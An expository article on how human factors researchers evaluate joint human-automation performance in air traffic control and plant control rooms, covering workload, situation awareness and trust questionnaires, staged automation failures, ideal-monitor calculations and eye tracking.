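# Evaluating How Well People and Automation Perform Together in Air Traffic Control and Process Control

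## What is being evaluated, and why testing the parts is not enough

Air traffic controllers and the operators of nuclear and chemical plants do hazardous work through screens, using software that detects and predicts trouble, advises on it and sometimes deals with it without being instructed to. Joint performance is how well a person and an automated tool do such a task together, as distinct from how well either does it alone. Established methods examine the two separately, with licensing examinations for the person and engineering tests for the tool. Specialists in human factors, the study of people at work in technical systems, examine the pair, but they still disagree about what to measure.

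### Two jobs

An en route controller handles aircraft flying between airports within a block of airspace called a sector, and the controller's first duty is to keep them apart. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe the basic course at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. Trainees learn to keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, either of which is enough. According to *Radar Separation*, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's orders to controllers, the American en route horizontal minimum below 60,000 feet is also 5 miles, or 3 miles in certain defined areas at lower altitudes. A conflict is a pair of aircraft on course to come closer than the minimum.

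The figures convey little of the skill involved. NATS teaches its trainees to give instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if the controller never spoke again. Suppose a pilot wants to climb through the level of another aircraft. The controller can stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, or turn the other aircraft to pass behind and then let the climb continue. Meanwhile the controller is planning for traffic that has not yet arrived, and agreeing with neighbouring sectors where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary. An observer can see little of this planning, which makes it hard to measure.

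A control-room operator in a nuclear or chemical plant looks after a physical process. In a nuclear plant, a small crew watches pressures, temperatures, water levels and flows, starts and stops pumps, opens and closes valves, and follows written procedures when something goes wrong. In a chemical plant, one operator may supervise hundreds of automatic control loops, each holding a single quantity at a chosen value. The operator changes these values, judges the alarms and sends colleagues out to look at equipment. The work has a different rhythm from air traffic control, because hours may pass with little to do before the crew has to work out, from several readings that have begun to drift, what has happened inside a vessel that nobody can see into.

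### What the tools do

The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, which can include gathering and analysing information, advising, and acting. The standard early treatment for air traffic control is *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), by an expert panel of the US National Research Council. It rates the automation of decisions on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts without involving the person. The panel put the handling of information on a separate scale because a tool can sort and predict a great deal without deciding anything.

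| Degree of automation | Air traffic control | Nuclear or chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar tracks and flight data on one display | Sensor readings and their trends |
| Analysing it | Alerts of imminent conflicts; prediction of later ones | Alarms, and software that sorts them by importance |
| Advising | Landing sequences; changes to routes and schedules | Computerised procedures that display the next step and check whether its conditions hold |
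| Acting | Automatic offer of an aircraft to the next sector | Feedback control of level, flow and temperature; automatic shutdown |

Most of the controller's tools provide analysis and leave the decisions to the controller. The American conflict predictor, described in the FAA's *Decision Support Tools*, predicts each aircraft's path from its flight plan, the forecast winds, the aircraft type's performance and the radar track, and displays an alert when two paths come too close. A controller can also enter a possible solution to see whether it produces new alerts, but has to think of the solution first. Carvell and colleagues write that no system in use anywhere automates the controller's decisions, and that the nearest thing, EUROCONTROL's ARGOS prototype, is not yet in operation. That seems right for separating aircraft. It is a little strong for arrivals, since American controllers had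 already accepted software that puts aircraft in order for landing by the time of the National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), the same panel's first report.

Traffic flow planners have recently begun to receive automated advice as well. In September 2026 the FAA launched SMART at three airports around Washington. This AI system proposes small changes to flights to reduce congestion, while controllers still keep the aircraft apart. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the planning runs from hours to weeks ahead, that FAA staff review every suggestion, and that the purpose is to cut delays rather than improve safety.

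Process plants adopted higher levels of automation long ago. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down by itself when certain readings pass their limits, and the crew learns of it afterwards, which is about level 7. Ordinary feedback control acts continuously and can hide a fault. If a tank springs a slow leak, the level controller opens the inlet valve slightly further and keeps the liquid level steady. An operator who watches only that level sees nothing wrong until the valve can open no further.

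### Two searchers

Carvell and colleagues put AI agents through the NATS course, an unusually clear example of testing one part alone. Each agent controls traffic in three simulated thirty-minute exercises that its developers have not seen. Instructors grade it much as they would a student, on safety, controlling, planning and coordination. This test is far more realistic than the simplified puzzles common in research on the subject. But even if an agent passed every exercise, we would not know how well it would work with a certified controller at one workstation. A small calculation shows why.

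Say a controller working alone misses 4 conflicts in every 100, and a tool misses 5 in every 100. Assume too that the controller deals properly with any conflict the tool does flag. Then the pair can miss only what the tool misses, and

joint miss rate = tool's miss rate × share of those missed conflicts that the controller also misses.

If the controller and the tool search independently, the controller overlooks 4 in 100 of the tool's misses, the same rate as when working alone. The joint miss rate is then 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 2 in 1,000, which is one-twentieth of the controller's rate alone. But if the controller stops searching while the tool is silent, the share of the tool's misses that the controller also overlooks rises to 1, and the pair misses 5 in 100, more than the controller misses alone. The break-even share is 0.8, so the tool reduces misses only if the controller still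 catches more than one in five of the tool's misses.

Neither separate test can supply the share, and there are good reasons to doubt the 4 in 100. One is that the person's and the tool's errors can have the same cause. The American predictor uses the flight plan in the computer, so if a controller clears an aircraft to a new altitude and forgets to enter it, the tool keeps predicting from the old one. Controllers can also switch the prediction off for a particular aircraft, and must remember to restart it before handing the aircraft on. In both cases, the lack of an alert doesn't show that the aircraft is safe. The FAA instructs controllers to scan actively for alerts and to evaluate each one. It is much harder to establish whether they also keep looking for conflicts that raise no alert, because looking leaves no record.

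The National Research Council panel pointed out that people do not fit the assumption behind the fault trees of reliability engineering, which combine the failure rates of components as if each failed independently. A controller who knows that a tool is unreliable may watch more closely to compensate, which would push the share below 4 in 100. Another may become frustrated or confused by the same tool and do worse. A trainee may notice a senior colleague's mistake at the same console and keep quiet.

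### Rare events and changed habits

Serious events are rare, which makes it hard to measure how well people and automation perform together. Accidents directly attributable to air traffic control are extremely rare, and even losses of separation are infrequent, according to the National Research Council's 1997 report. The report cites a search by McCoy and Funk of American accident investigations back to 1973, which found 29 cases involving air traffic control. Evaluators therefore cannot compare two designs by waiting for accidents, and even milder incidents accumulate slowly.

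Simulation is of limited help. In the example above, 100 simulated conflicts would include only about 5 that the tool misses, and the entire difference between a joint rate of 2 in 1,000 and one of 50 in 1,000 depends on what the controller does with those 5. Rarity also makes the misses harder for the controller to catch. The panel listed detecting unexpected, infrequent events among the weaknesses of skilled controllers, and a good tool's failures are both unexpected and infrequent.

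The other difficulty is that the operator's behaviour changes once the tool is there, and may go on changing for months. Skills fade with disuse. The panel described the effect on safety as a margin between the time the controller needs to recover from a failure of the tool and the time the traffic allows. Automation may lengthen the time needed by weakening the controller's skills and grasp of the situation. If the tool also lets more aircraft into the sector, it shortens the time available. The panel called its curve for recovery time plausible but hypothetical. It also allowed that automation could shorten recovery time, since a tool that takes over some of the work can leave the controller more attention for keeping track of the traffic.

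### The early case for simulation

The FAA requested the panel at a time when members of Congress worried that automation would push controllers aside and leave nobody able to step in when equipment failed. The panel recommended continuing to automate, with conditions. Its 1998 summary said that for tasks with high uncertainty and risk, decision automation should do no more than suggest a preferred option. The panel also recommended that controllers help develop the tools, and that the tools be evaluated in human-in-the-loop simulation, in which real controllers work simulated traffic in real time, then introduced gradually and monitored closely in service.

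The panel worried about the alternative of rapid prototyping, in which controllers try out a mock-up and give their opinion. Prototypes are cheap and good at exposing hopeless ideas early. But people sometimes prefer the design with which they perform worse, and favourable opinions may lead designers to think they can skip performance tests. *Flight to the Future* recommends prototyping in addition to full simulation with performance data, never in place of it.

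The same report describes several weaknesses of simulation. Volunteers are usually experienced and keen, and sessions are short, so results can be too favourable. Boredom, night shifts and the short cuts that develop in a real control centre are mostly missing. A simulator may look real enough to fool a visitor, but there is still no rule for how realistic it must be to give valid results. People in an experiment also know that something may be about to happen, and the National Research Council panel asked for research on how to use response times from such sessions to estimate those on ordinary working days.

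Field trials fill some of the gap left by simulators. When Heathrow tried a lower base for its holding patterns, where arriving aircraft circle until they can land, no available simulator could cover all the neighbouring sectors. V. D. Hopkin, a British specialist in the psychology of air traffic control, told the panel that one of the most sensitive measures in the live trial was when controllers were willing to try the change and when they refused to continue.

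The FAA has since used simulation to study the problem of the two searchers. *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) examined how reliable a conflict predictor's alerts need to be. The panel's advice about involving users has been followed less well. At SMART's launch, the controllers' union said it had taken no part in the tool's design, testing or implementation (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). This omission matters less than it would for a conflict predictor, because SMART is a planning tool and does not separate aircraft, but controllers will be handling the traffic it rearranges.

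### Four answers to the question of what to measure

Evaluators who use simulation still have to decide what to record. Many human factors psychologists would record the operator's workload (the mental effort a task demands relative to what the operator can give), situation awareness (the operator's current knowledge of what is happening and what will happen next), and trust (the willingness to act on what the automation indicates). They include Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland, who developed the most widely used workload questionnaire, and Mica Endsley, who developed the most widely used measure of situation awareness. They argue that good results can hide a shrinking reserve of mental capacity. Controllers under pressure shorten their radio messages and keep the aircraft apart as before, so the number of errors would not change until the reserve ran out.

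Other researchers distrust reports of inner states and instead compare operators' behaviour with a calculated standard. They use a tool's reliability and the frequency of conflicts to work out how often an operator should check the tool and when to follow its alerts. Part of the mathematics comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell real conflicts from harmless pairs of aircraft from how readily they raise the alarm. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machinery, insisted that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out what ideal monitoring would look like. An operator who seldom checks a very reliable tool may be checking it as often as the standard requires.

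Reliability engineers want to know the probability of human error. Human reliability analysis developed in nuclear power, where Alan Swain and others sought to include human errors in a plant's risk calculation in the same way as pump and valve failures. They use the human error probability, which is the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities to make them. The 1998 panel advised extreme caution with the resulting totals because error rates vary so much with fatigue, stress and experience, and it thought air traffic control would need massive data collection before even rough estimates were possible. It saw more value in a nuclear safety study by Hall and colleagues, which assumed human error rates and then multiplied them up and down to find where in the plant human error greatly affected the risk and where it hardly did.

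The remaining option is to test the whole control room in realistic scenarios, with a real crew, its procedures and its displays. Nuclear regulators ask for this as a final step before a new or rebuilt control room goes into service. David Woods and Nadine Sarter, who study how people and complex systems fail together, also want to test the whole system, but they object to leaving the test until last. They called validation at the end of a project a "fig leaf". By then the design is finished and most of the money is spent, so the test tends to justify the design instead of helping to improve it.

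## Rating and probing the operator: workload, situation awareness and trust

Evaluators can measure how hard controllers are working, how much they know about their traffic, and how willing they are to act on a tool's alerts, even in simulated sessions where nothing goes wrong. This is the main advantage of these measures, because losses of separation are rare.

Endsley's theory of how poor situation awareness leads to accidents divides awareness into three levels. At level 1, a controller perceives the elements, such as a northbound aircraft at 33,000 feet. At level 2, the controller understands what they mean together, for instance that this aircraft must climb through another's altitude. At level 3, the controller projects what will happen, for instance that the two will meet near the sector boundary in six minutes. As Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003) explain in *The Development of Situation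 Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, her model puts awareness before decisions and decisions before performance. A controller's awareness can therefore decline while luck or a watchful colleague keeps the aircraft apart.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens advised designers to judge a planned degree of automation first by its effects on the operator (workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill) and only then by its reliability and how serious its errors would be. In 2008 they answered critics who called workload, awareness and trust folk notions, arguing that all three are measurable and distinct from performance. The distinction matters when fixing a tool, because one tool may slow controllers down by overloading them and another by hiding the traffic, and these problems need different fixes.

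EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across much of Europe, took up the programme in *SHAPE*, a project that began in 2000. The researchers identified seven issues that might decide whether new automation succeeds or fails: trust, situation awareness, teamwork, changing skills, recovery from system failure, workload, and the age of the controllers. They produced questionnaires on workload, awareness, teamwork and trust. When they published the first versions of the awareness and trust questionnaires in 2003, they had not yet tested whether poor scores go with poor performance.

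### Workload

Hart and Staveland's NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a workload questionnaire. After a session, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number means more load on every scale. The operator then compares the six items in fifteen pairs, picking the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. An item's weight is the number of times the operator picks it, from 0 to 5, so the weights add up to 15.

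overall score = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

A controller coming off a busy session might produce these figures:

| Item | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 15 | 960 |

The score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which here gives 50. A colleague with identical ratings who thought physical demand mattered most and mental demand least could score as low as 35. The weighted score therefore depends on what the operator considers workload to be, as well as how much of it there was. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same method.

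Operators fill in the NASA-TLX after the task, so it cannot show when their workload rose. To find that out, evaluators interrupt them for ratings while they work. In the American method, the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT), a tone sounds every three minutes and the controller has 20 seconds to press a number from 1 to 10 on a panel beside the radar screen. Low numbers mean the controller can do every task easily, and the highest mean some tasks must go unfinished. European simulations use a five-point equivalent called Instantaneous Self-Assessment.

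Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, had sixteen controllers at the FAA's Hughes Technical Center use ATWIT alongside the NASA-TLX and several other instruments. The repeated ATWIT ratings showed a difference that a single score at the end would have hidden. In lighter traffic the ratings gradually fell through the session as controllers caught up and began to plan ahead, but in heavy traffic they stayed level.

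The same study also gives a reason for caution about self-ratings. In heavy traffic, the researchers saw controllers leave tasks unfinished, which the scale's definitions place near the top, but the average workload rating was only moderate. The average hides the fact that some controllers rated their workload very high. Even so, Willems and Heiney concluded that controllers had underestimated their workload.

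### Situation awareness

Endsley's instrument is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The evaluator stops the simulation at a moment the controller cannot predict and blanks the screens. The controller marks where each aircraft was on an empty map of the sector, then answers questions about those aircraft at all three levels: their altitude and heading, whether each is following its instructions, which pairs are losing separation, and which aircraft will soon need handing over. The evaluator checks the answers against the simulator's record. In the American study, an answer counted as correct if it was within 7 miles for position, 300 feet for altitude, 20 knots for speed and 15 degrees for heading. The score is the percentage correct, and a blank answer counts as an error.

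Researchers at the University of Oklahoma, including Francis Durso, think that testing a controller's memory of the display measures the wrong thing. A controller does not need to memorise a call sign that is on the screen, and may do better to save the effort. Good awareness often means knowing where to look. The researchers' Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) therefore leaves the traffic running and the displays on. The evaluator rings the controller's ordinary landline and asks a question such as which of two aircraft is lower. The time taken to pick up the telephone indicates workload, and the time from the question to a correct answer indicates awareness.

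SAGAT and SPAM could give opposite results for the same tool. If software lists every predicted conflict on a side display, controllers might stop remembering the conflicts, which would lower their SAGAT scores, but find them faster when asked, which would improve their SPAM times. Whether it matters that controllers remember less depends on whether the list will be available and correct when they need it.

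Results from the Hughes Technical Center favour the Oklahoma view, at least for details. Controllers who had just been handling 25 or 35 aircraft placed only about a fifth of them correctly on the map and did even worse on call signs. They got about 60 per cent of headings right. Yet they scored well on whether aircraft had received their instructions and were following them, which is level 2 awareness. This pattern is odd if controllers build understanding from remembered facts. Willems and Heiney did not claim that it refutes Endsley's model, since controllers may convert raw facts into some other form as they work. The map was also on a laptop much smaller than the radar display, and many of the missing aircraft probably no longer mattered. Even so, the researchers saw no point in asking for exact values again.

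They also found that controllers scored higher on questions about instructions in heavy traffic than in light traffic, probably because the evaluators asked only about aircraft that a controller had placed on the map. In heavy traffic those were the few that mattered, but in light traffic controllers also remembered unimportant aircraft and then missed questions about them.

EUROCONTROL needed a way to measure situation awareness in simulations that run several sectors at once. Jeannot and colleagues reviewed nine methods and rejected SAGAT, partly because halting the simulation was too disruptive. Evaluators also have to script SAGAT's questions for one sector, and the method treats every aircraft as equally important. The team preferred SPAM, but it also needs prepared questions, which controllers' decisions soon make obsolete in a large simulation. In their adaptation, SASHA (Situation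 Awareness for SHAPE), an experienced controller devises the questions and chooses when to ask them as the traffic develops.

SASHA also has a questionnaire for the end of each run, for projects that cannot spare an expert observer. The team drew on interviews with French controllers, several of whom also trained newcomers on the job, and with instructors at EUROCONTROL's training institute. The instructors recognised fading awareness by signs such as forgetting to transfer an aircraft, fixing on one problem, or starting to be surprised. One defined awareness as "what you need to know not to be surprised". It is better to ask controllers about such signs than to have them rate their understanding in the abstract from 1 to 7. But as with any self-report, controllers cannot report an aircraft they never noticed.

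### Trust

A trust score needs to be read alongside a measure of the tool's reliability. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, point out that trust belongs to the person and reliability to the tool, so low trust in a poor tool is correct and high trust in it is dangerous. EUROCONTROL wanted a way to measure trust, and a companion volume of the same name by Goillau, Kelly and colleagues (2003) describes the result, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI).

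In the version tested, a controller rates overall trust in the system from 0 to 100 per cent before and after the day's runs. The controller also rates seven things thought to make up trust (reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness) and says how important each is. A further chart shows how the controller's trust is divided among the tools, colleagues, pilots and the controller's own ability.

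The team tested SATI twice at EUROCONTROL's experimental centre near Paris in late 2000, revising it in between. In November, four Irish and Romanian controllers used it in a simulation of airspace around Reims with tools for detecting and managing conflicts. They could complete most of it but had trouble ranking the seven components. In December, twenty Scandinavian and German controllers used the revised version, first without a conflict detection tool and the next day with one. The simulation had suffered technical faults the week before, and trust scores were low. Goillau and colleagues took the low scores as a sign that the index responds to reliability. They may be right, but frustrated controllers would also have given low scores.

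The December group objected to the questions. They said that they either trusted a tool or did not, and that "57 per cent trust" meant nothing to them, but that their confidence in it did vary. On a further questionnaire, 78 per cent agreed that trust is all or nothing, and 78 per cent agreed that they had varying degrees of confidence in automation. Two former British controllers similarly told the team that they used equipment if it worked and was useful, and that this was trust.

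Goillau and colleagues called this a key finding, and it contradicts earlier research on process control, in which Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee had operators of a simulated milk pasteuriser rate their trust on continuous scales and found that it rose and fell by degrees. But much of the disagreement seems to be about words. The process-control researchers measured a feeling that the controllers call confidence, while the controllers use "trust" for the decision to use the tool. Moray, who reviewed the work, suggested that the two views could fit together because an underlying quantity can vary smoothly and still act like a switch once it passes a threshold. The controllers' own account supports him, since they would use a trusted tool only when they were confident enough in it for the situation, and they admitted to watching some colleagues, pilots and systems more closely than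 others. Language may also have contributed, because most of them were answering in a second language and some European languages have a single word for trust and confidence.

Just over half of the controllers said that a tool must reach a minimum reliability before they would use it, and they put that minimum between 99.95 and 100 per cent. When asked how often automation could acceptably fail, they answered never, or once a year. One explained that after an accident a judge would ask why a controller had relied on a tool without trusting it. Moray advised asking controllers how many failures they had encountered in the past month, to find out whether such figures came from experience or wishful thinking. The severity of a failure also mattered. The controllers would forgive a tool for missing a complicated conflict between merging aircraft, but not for missing two aircraft flying head-on.

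The team responded by drafting a new version that asked a yes-or-no question about trust and used percentages to rate confidence. The team had not been able to compare SATI scores with any objective measure of the controllers' work. In 2007, EUROCONTROL revised all four SHAPE questionnaires to make them easier to use and improve their statistical properties.

The main alternative is a general-purpose scale that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. The operator rates twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, for example that the system is dependable, and five express distrust, for example that it is deceptive. Evaluators usually reverse the distrust items and average all twelve, on the assumption that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension. The SATI team avoided the scale because they feared its emotional wording might turn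 controllers against a tool.

In two simulations in 2013, NASA researchers gave retired controllers a shortened version of the scale, using seven and then eight of its twelve items, reworded for air traffic (Mercer, Hunt and Martin, 2014, *Adapting a Human–Automation Trust Scale*). Answers to the items agreed closely, which shows that the items measure the same thing but not that they measure trust. The researchers wanted a score that reflected a controller's settled attitude and held steady when, for example, a wrong weather forecast made the tool temporarily inaccurate. The SATI team, however, had considered it a strength that their index changed with the automation's reliability. An evaluator choosing between these scales is therefore also deciding whether to treat a change in score during a session as information or as noise.

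### All the instruments at once

The study at the Hughes Technical Center is valuable because it measured awareness, workload, visual scanning, trust and performance in the same people during the same sessions. The sixteen controllers worked in pairs, with one at the radar position talking to pilots and the other at the data position coordinating with neighbouring sectors and operating the new tool. They swapped positions between runs. Each pair worked under two levels of traffic and three levels of automation. The lowest level of automation had paper flight strips, on which controllers note each aircraft's progress. The middle level replaced the strips with an electronic list that marked aircraft with a predicted conflict. The highest added a graphic display of the conflicts and a way to test a solution before using it.

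Willems and Heiney's results are less definite than their abstract, which states that more automation lowered awareness and raised workload. Because they ran many statistical tests, they set a stricter threshold for each one and called anything that fell just short a trend. None of automation's effects on any single awareness measure passed that threshold, and the trends did not all point the same way. Controllers answered fewer general questions about the sector correctly as automation increased. On other questions they did worst with the middle level of automation, and about as well with the full tool as with paper. An expert observer saw no effect on awareness. The first ten controllers had missed some of the conditions, and the researchers filled the gaps with overall averages, which tends to blur differences between conditions.

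The evidence on workload is somewhat better. Controllers reported working harder with the full tool than with paper strips, and their highest ATWIT rating of the session was higher with the full tool than with the middle level. Average ATWIT ratings also rose, but only as a trend. The researchers chose controllers who had never used such software and gave them three days' training, so the extra workload may have come from learning the tool. The study cannot show whether it would have faded after six months.

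On trust, controllers rated the full tool better at predicting outcomes than the middle level, probably because the electronic list marked an aircraft as in conflict without identifying the other aircraft. They also rated the tool as less able to foresee conflicts in heavy traffic, when they most needed help, although the software was the same.

The researchers could explain some of this from what they saw. Eye tracking confirmed that data controllers spent less time looking at the radar once they had the tool, and they gave their partners less of the usual help, such as moving aircraft labels that overlapped. The pairs had 30 losses of separation in all, too few for statistical tests. Losses were more frequent with the full tool than with paper, but shorter. The expert observer, who mostly watched the radar controller, tended to score the pairs slightly higher on communication and on setting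 priorities when they had automation. Awareness improved on some questions and worsened on others, so measuring the operators' state did not settle what the performance data left open.

### What the measuring costs

| Instrument | When the operator responds | Cost during the task |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | After the session | None |
| ATWIT | Every three minutes | A button to press within 20 seconds |
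| SAGAT | When the evaluator stops the simulation | Traffic and screens disappear |
| SPAM | While working | A telephone call to answer and a search of the display |
| SASHA, live version | While working | Much as for SPAM |
| SASHA questionnaire | After each run | None |
| SATI | Before and after the day's runs | None |
| Jian scale | After a session | None |

EUROCONTROL describes its questionnaires as making minimal demands on participants, which is fair, but controllers must answer from memory about half an hour or more of work. The live methods avoid this but add to the work they are measuring. In the Hughes Technical Center study, controllers found ATWIT a minor nuisance in general, but more of one in heavy traffic with the full tool. It was therefore most intrusive in the condition whose workload was most in question.

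Questions about situation awareness disrupt controllers' work more than workload ratings do. The FAA's operational computer could not pause, so Willems and Heiney asked their SAGAT questions only once, at the end of each run. For use during the run, they built a hybrid of SAGAT and SPAM that replaced the radar picture for a few seconds with a partly blanked copy. The hybrid and the ATWIT rating together kept controllers from seeing their traffic for about 15 seconds at a time, which would add up to a twelfth of the session if it happened every three minutes. Controllers who expect to be asked about headings will also start watching headings, and may then appear more aware than colleagues in an ordinary control room.

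These instruments all need an operator, so they could not be used in the 2026 trial of AI agents on the NATS training course, where the agents worked alone. If such an agent worked beside a controller, the SAGAT items on instructions would show whether the controller knew what the agent had already told each aircraft. Researchers would also need new questions, because every item on the American list concerns the traffic, not what the agent is about to do.

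## Measuring attention: what operators check and what they miss

To find lapses that questionnaires cannot reveal, an evaluator has to make the tool fail without warning during a simulation and see whether the operator notices and how quickly. It also helps to record where operators look, or which readings they open before accepting a tool's advice. Researchers rarely dispute these records, but they disagree about what standard to judge operators by, because nobody can watch everything and an operator who misses something may still have been dividing attention sensibly.

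### Staged failures

Much later work builds on an experiment by Raja Parasuraman's group at the Catholic University of America, described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). Twenty-four adults worked on a simplified flight simulation, using a joystick to keep a target centred and moving fuel between tanks while software monitored four gauges. A gauge drifted off centre sixteen times in every ten minutes. Usually the software lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key before the fault cleared by itself.

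Participants worked through twelve ten-minute blocks. In the first ten, the software's reliability was constant for half the participants, catching 14 of the 16 faults in each block for some and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. In the last two blocks, the software caught no faults for anyone.

Both halves started at about the same level. From the second block onwards, participants whose software varied in reliability caught significantly more of its failures, and after the fourth block they caught over 80 per cent. Those whose software had constant reliability caught only about a third. They improved once the software had stopped working altogether, but did not catch up. The researchers had expected this because they thought people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way, then stop revising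 it.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, added a test in which participants only had to watch the gauges. Participants then caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied. So the misses when they had other tasks came from how people divided their attention. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also concludes from the wider literature that operators miss automation failures when manual tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this.

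The detection rates themselves do not carry over to a control room, because they depend on how long each failure stayed visible. Suppose that an operator looks at a display at irregular moments, whenever other work allows, and that any look during a failure reveals it. Then

share of failures missed = e^(−d/T),

where d is how long a failure stays visible and T is the average time between looks. With ten-second failures, catching 80 per cent takes a look about every 6 seconds, and catching a third takes one about every 25 seconds. If the failures had lasted two minutes, the people who looked every 25 seconds would have missed fewer than 1 in 100. Conflicts between aircraft usually develop over minutes. A controller can therefore look at a given pair far less often than these participants looked at their gauges, and still see nearly every conflict in time.

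The time an operator takes to respond is more informative than a hit or miss. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had people handle simulated air traffic with a tool that sometimes failed to deal with a conflict, and timed how quickly they resolved it themselves. People whose tool did more of the task were slower. An evaluator can compare such times with the time the traffic would allow. But operators who never notice the conflict have no response time, and averaging only the others makes a bad design seem faster than it is. For example, if the three slowest people in a group of ten miss the conflict entirely, the group's average response time falls.

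A less dramatic method is to plant small deviations that require no action. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, software took over one task at a time and occasionally let the target drift or reacted late. When asked afterwards what they had noticed, participants reported 50 per cent of these deviations when the software was tracking the target, 40 per cent when it was watching the gauges and 25 per cent when it was managing the fuel. The researchers avoided asking after every block, because people who expect the question start looking for deviations. The method produces far more events than staged failures do, but it depends on memory, and participants may not bother to remember a harmless drift they noticed.

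### What an ideal monitor would miss

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer who studies how people and machines share control, objected that researchers usually treated missed failures as evidence of over-reliance. They argued that a miss shows only that the operator was not looking at the right moment, and that an operator with several things to watch will sometimes have good reason to look elsewhere. They said that showing over-reliance requires proof that the operator looked less often than an ideal monitor would. Moray called an operator who checks more often than the ideal, and neglects other work as a result, "sceptical".

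The formula above can show why even an ideal monitor misses things. Take a display whose failures stay visible for 5 minutes. Each look takes attention from the traffic, so let one look be the unit of cost, and say that missing a failure costs as much as 100 looks. If the display fails once every 50 minutes on average, a failure is present for about one-tenth of the time. One extra look, at a random moment, therefore has a 1 in 10 chance of falling within a failure. The look is useful only if the operator would otherwise have missed that failure. So

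expected saving from one more look = 100 × 1/10 × share of failures missed.

The ideal monitor keeps adding looks until this saving drops to 1, the penalty for a look, which happens when it misses 1 in 10 failures. If a display fails less often, each look is less likely to fall within a failure, so the ideal monitor stops adding looks sooner.

| Average time between failures | Ideal time between looks | Failures an ideal monitor misses |
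|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | about 2 minutes | 10 per cent |
| 250 minutes | about 7 minutes | 50 per cent |
| 500 minutes or more | never looks | 100 per cent |

An operator who misses half the failures of the 250-minute display is therefore monitoring it correctly. Checking it as often as the 50-minute display would catch 90 per cent of its failures, but for each failure that occurred, the operator would lose about 115 from looking and an average of another 10 from missing some failures. This total of 125 is worse than both the ideal monitor's 85 and the 100 that the operator would lose by never looking.

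An evaluator can't judge whether a controller checked often enough without specifying how bad a miss would have been. If missing one failure counts as much as 10,000 looks, the ideal monitor looks at the 250-minute display about once a minute and misses only 1 failure in 200. In the 1993 experiment, the researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel and also to catch whatever the software missed, but they didn't specify how bad a miss would be.

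Even so, two of its results are hard to reconcile with ideal monitoring. Participants whose software failed seven times in each block did not catch a significantly larger share of failures than those whose software failed twice, although an ideal monitor would look more often at the display that fails more. And participants whose software varied in reliability caught far more failures than those whose software was constant, without doing measurably worse on the joystick or fuel tasks, so the extra looks seem to have interfered very little with those tasks. With only six people at each level of constant reliability, the experiment could have missed modest differences. But the evidence suggests that people whose software had constant reliability were checking it too little.

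*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* puts Moray and Inagaki's demand into practice for a flight simulation of this sort. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored in ways that incurred higher penalties, at least at first, which supports the charge of over-reliance. But in this model the best strategy does not depend on how reliable the automation is, whereas in the example above it changes with the failure rate. Two reasonable ways of setting the penalties can therefore give different ideals, and the same operator might meet one and not the other.

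### Following the eyes

Missed failures give only indirect evidence of how often an operator looked, whereas an eye tracker measures this directly. Cameras follow the operator's gaze, and software assigns each pause of the eyes to an area of the display, such as the radar picture, the list of predicted conflicts or a particular aircraft.

Dwell time is the total time the gaze rests on an area. The scan path is the order in which the gaze moves between areas. It can show whether a controller looks at the two aircraft in a predicted conflict before acting, or acts on the list alone. The time since an operator last looked at a display is the most useful of the three measures for comparison with an ideal monitor, because averaging the gaps between looks gives T in the formula above.

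Dwell time is easier to misread. A controller may look at a label for a long time because it is important, or because it is badly designed and hard to read. The data controllers at the Hughes Technical Center may have looked at the radar less because they relied too much on the tool, or because it had taken over part of the search and they sensibly adjusted. The eye-tracking record would look the same either way. To tell which explanation is right, the evaluator needs to know how often the tool missed conflicts, how long those conflicts stayed visible on the radar, and what else the controller could have been doing.

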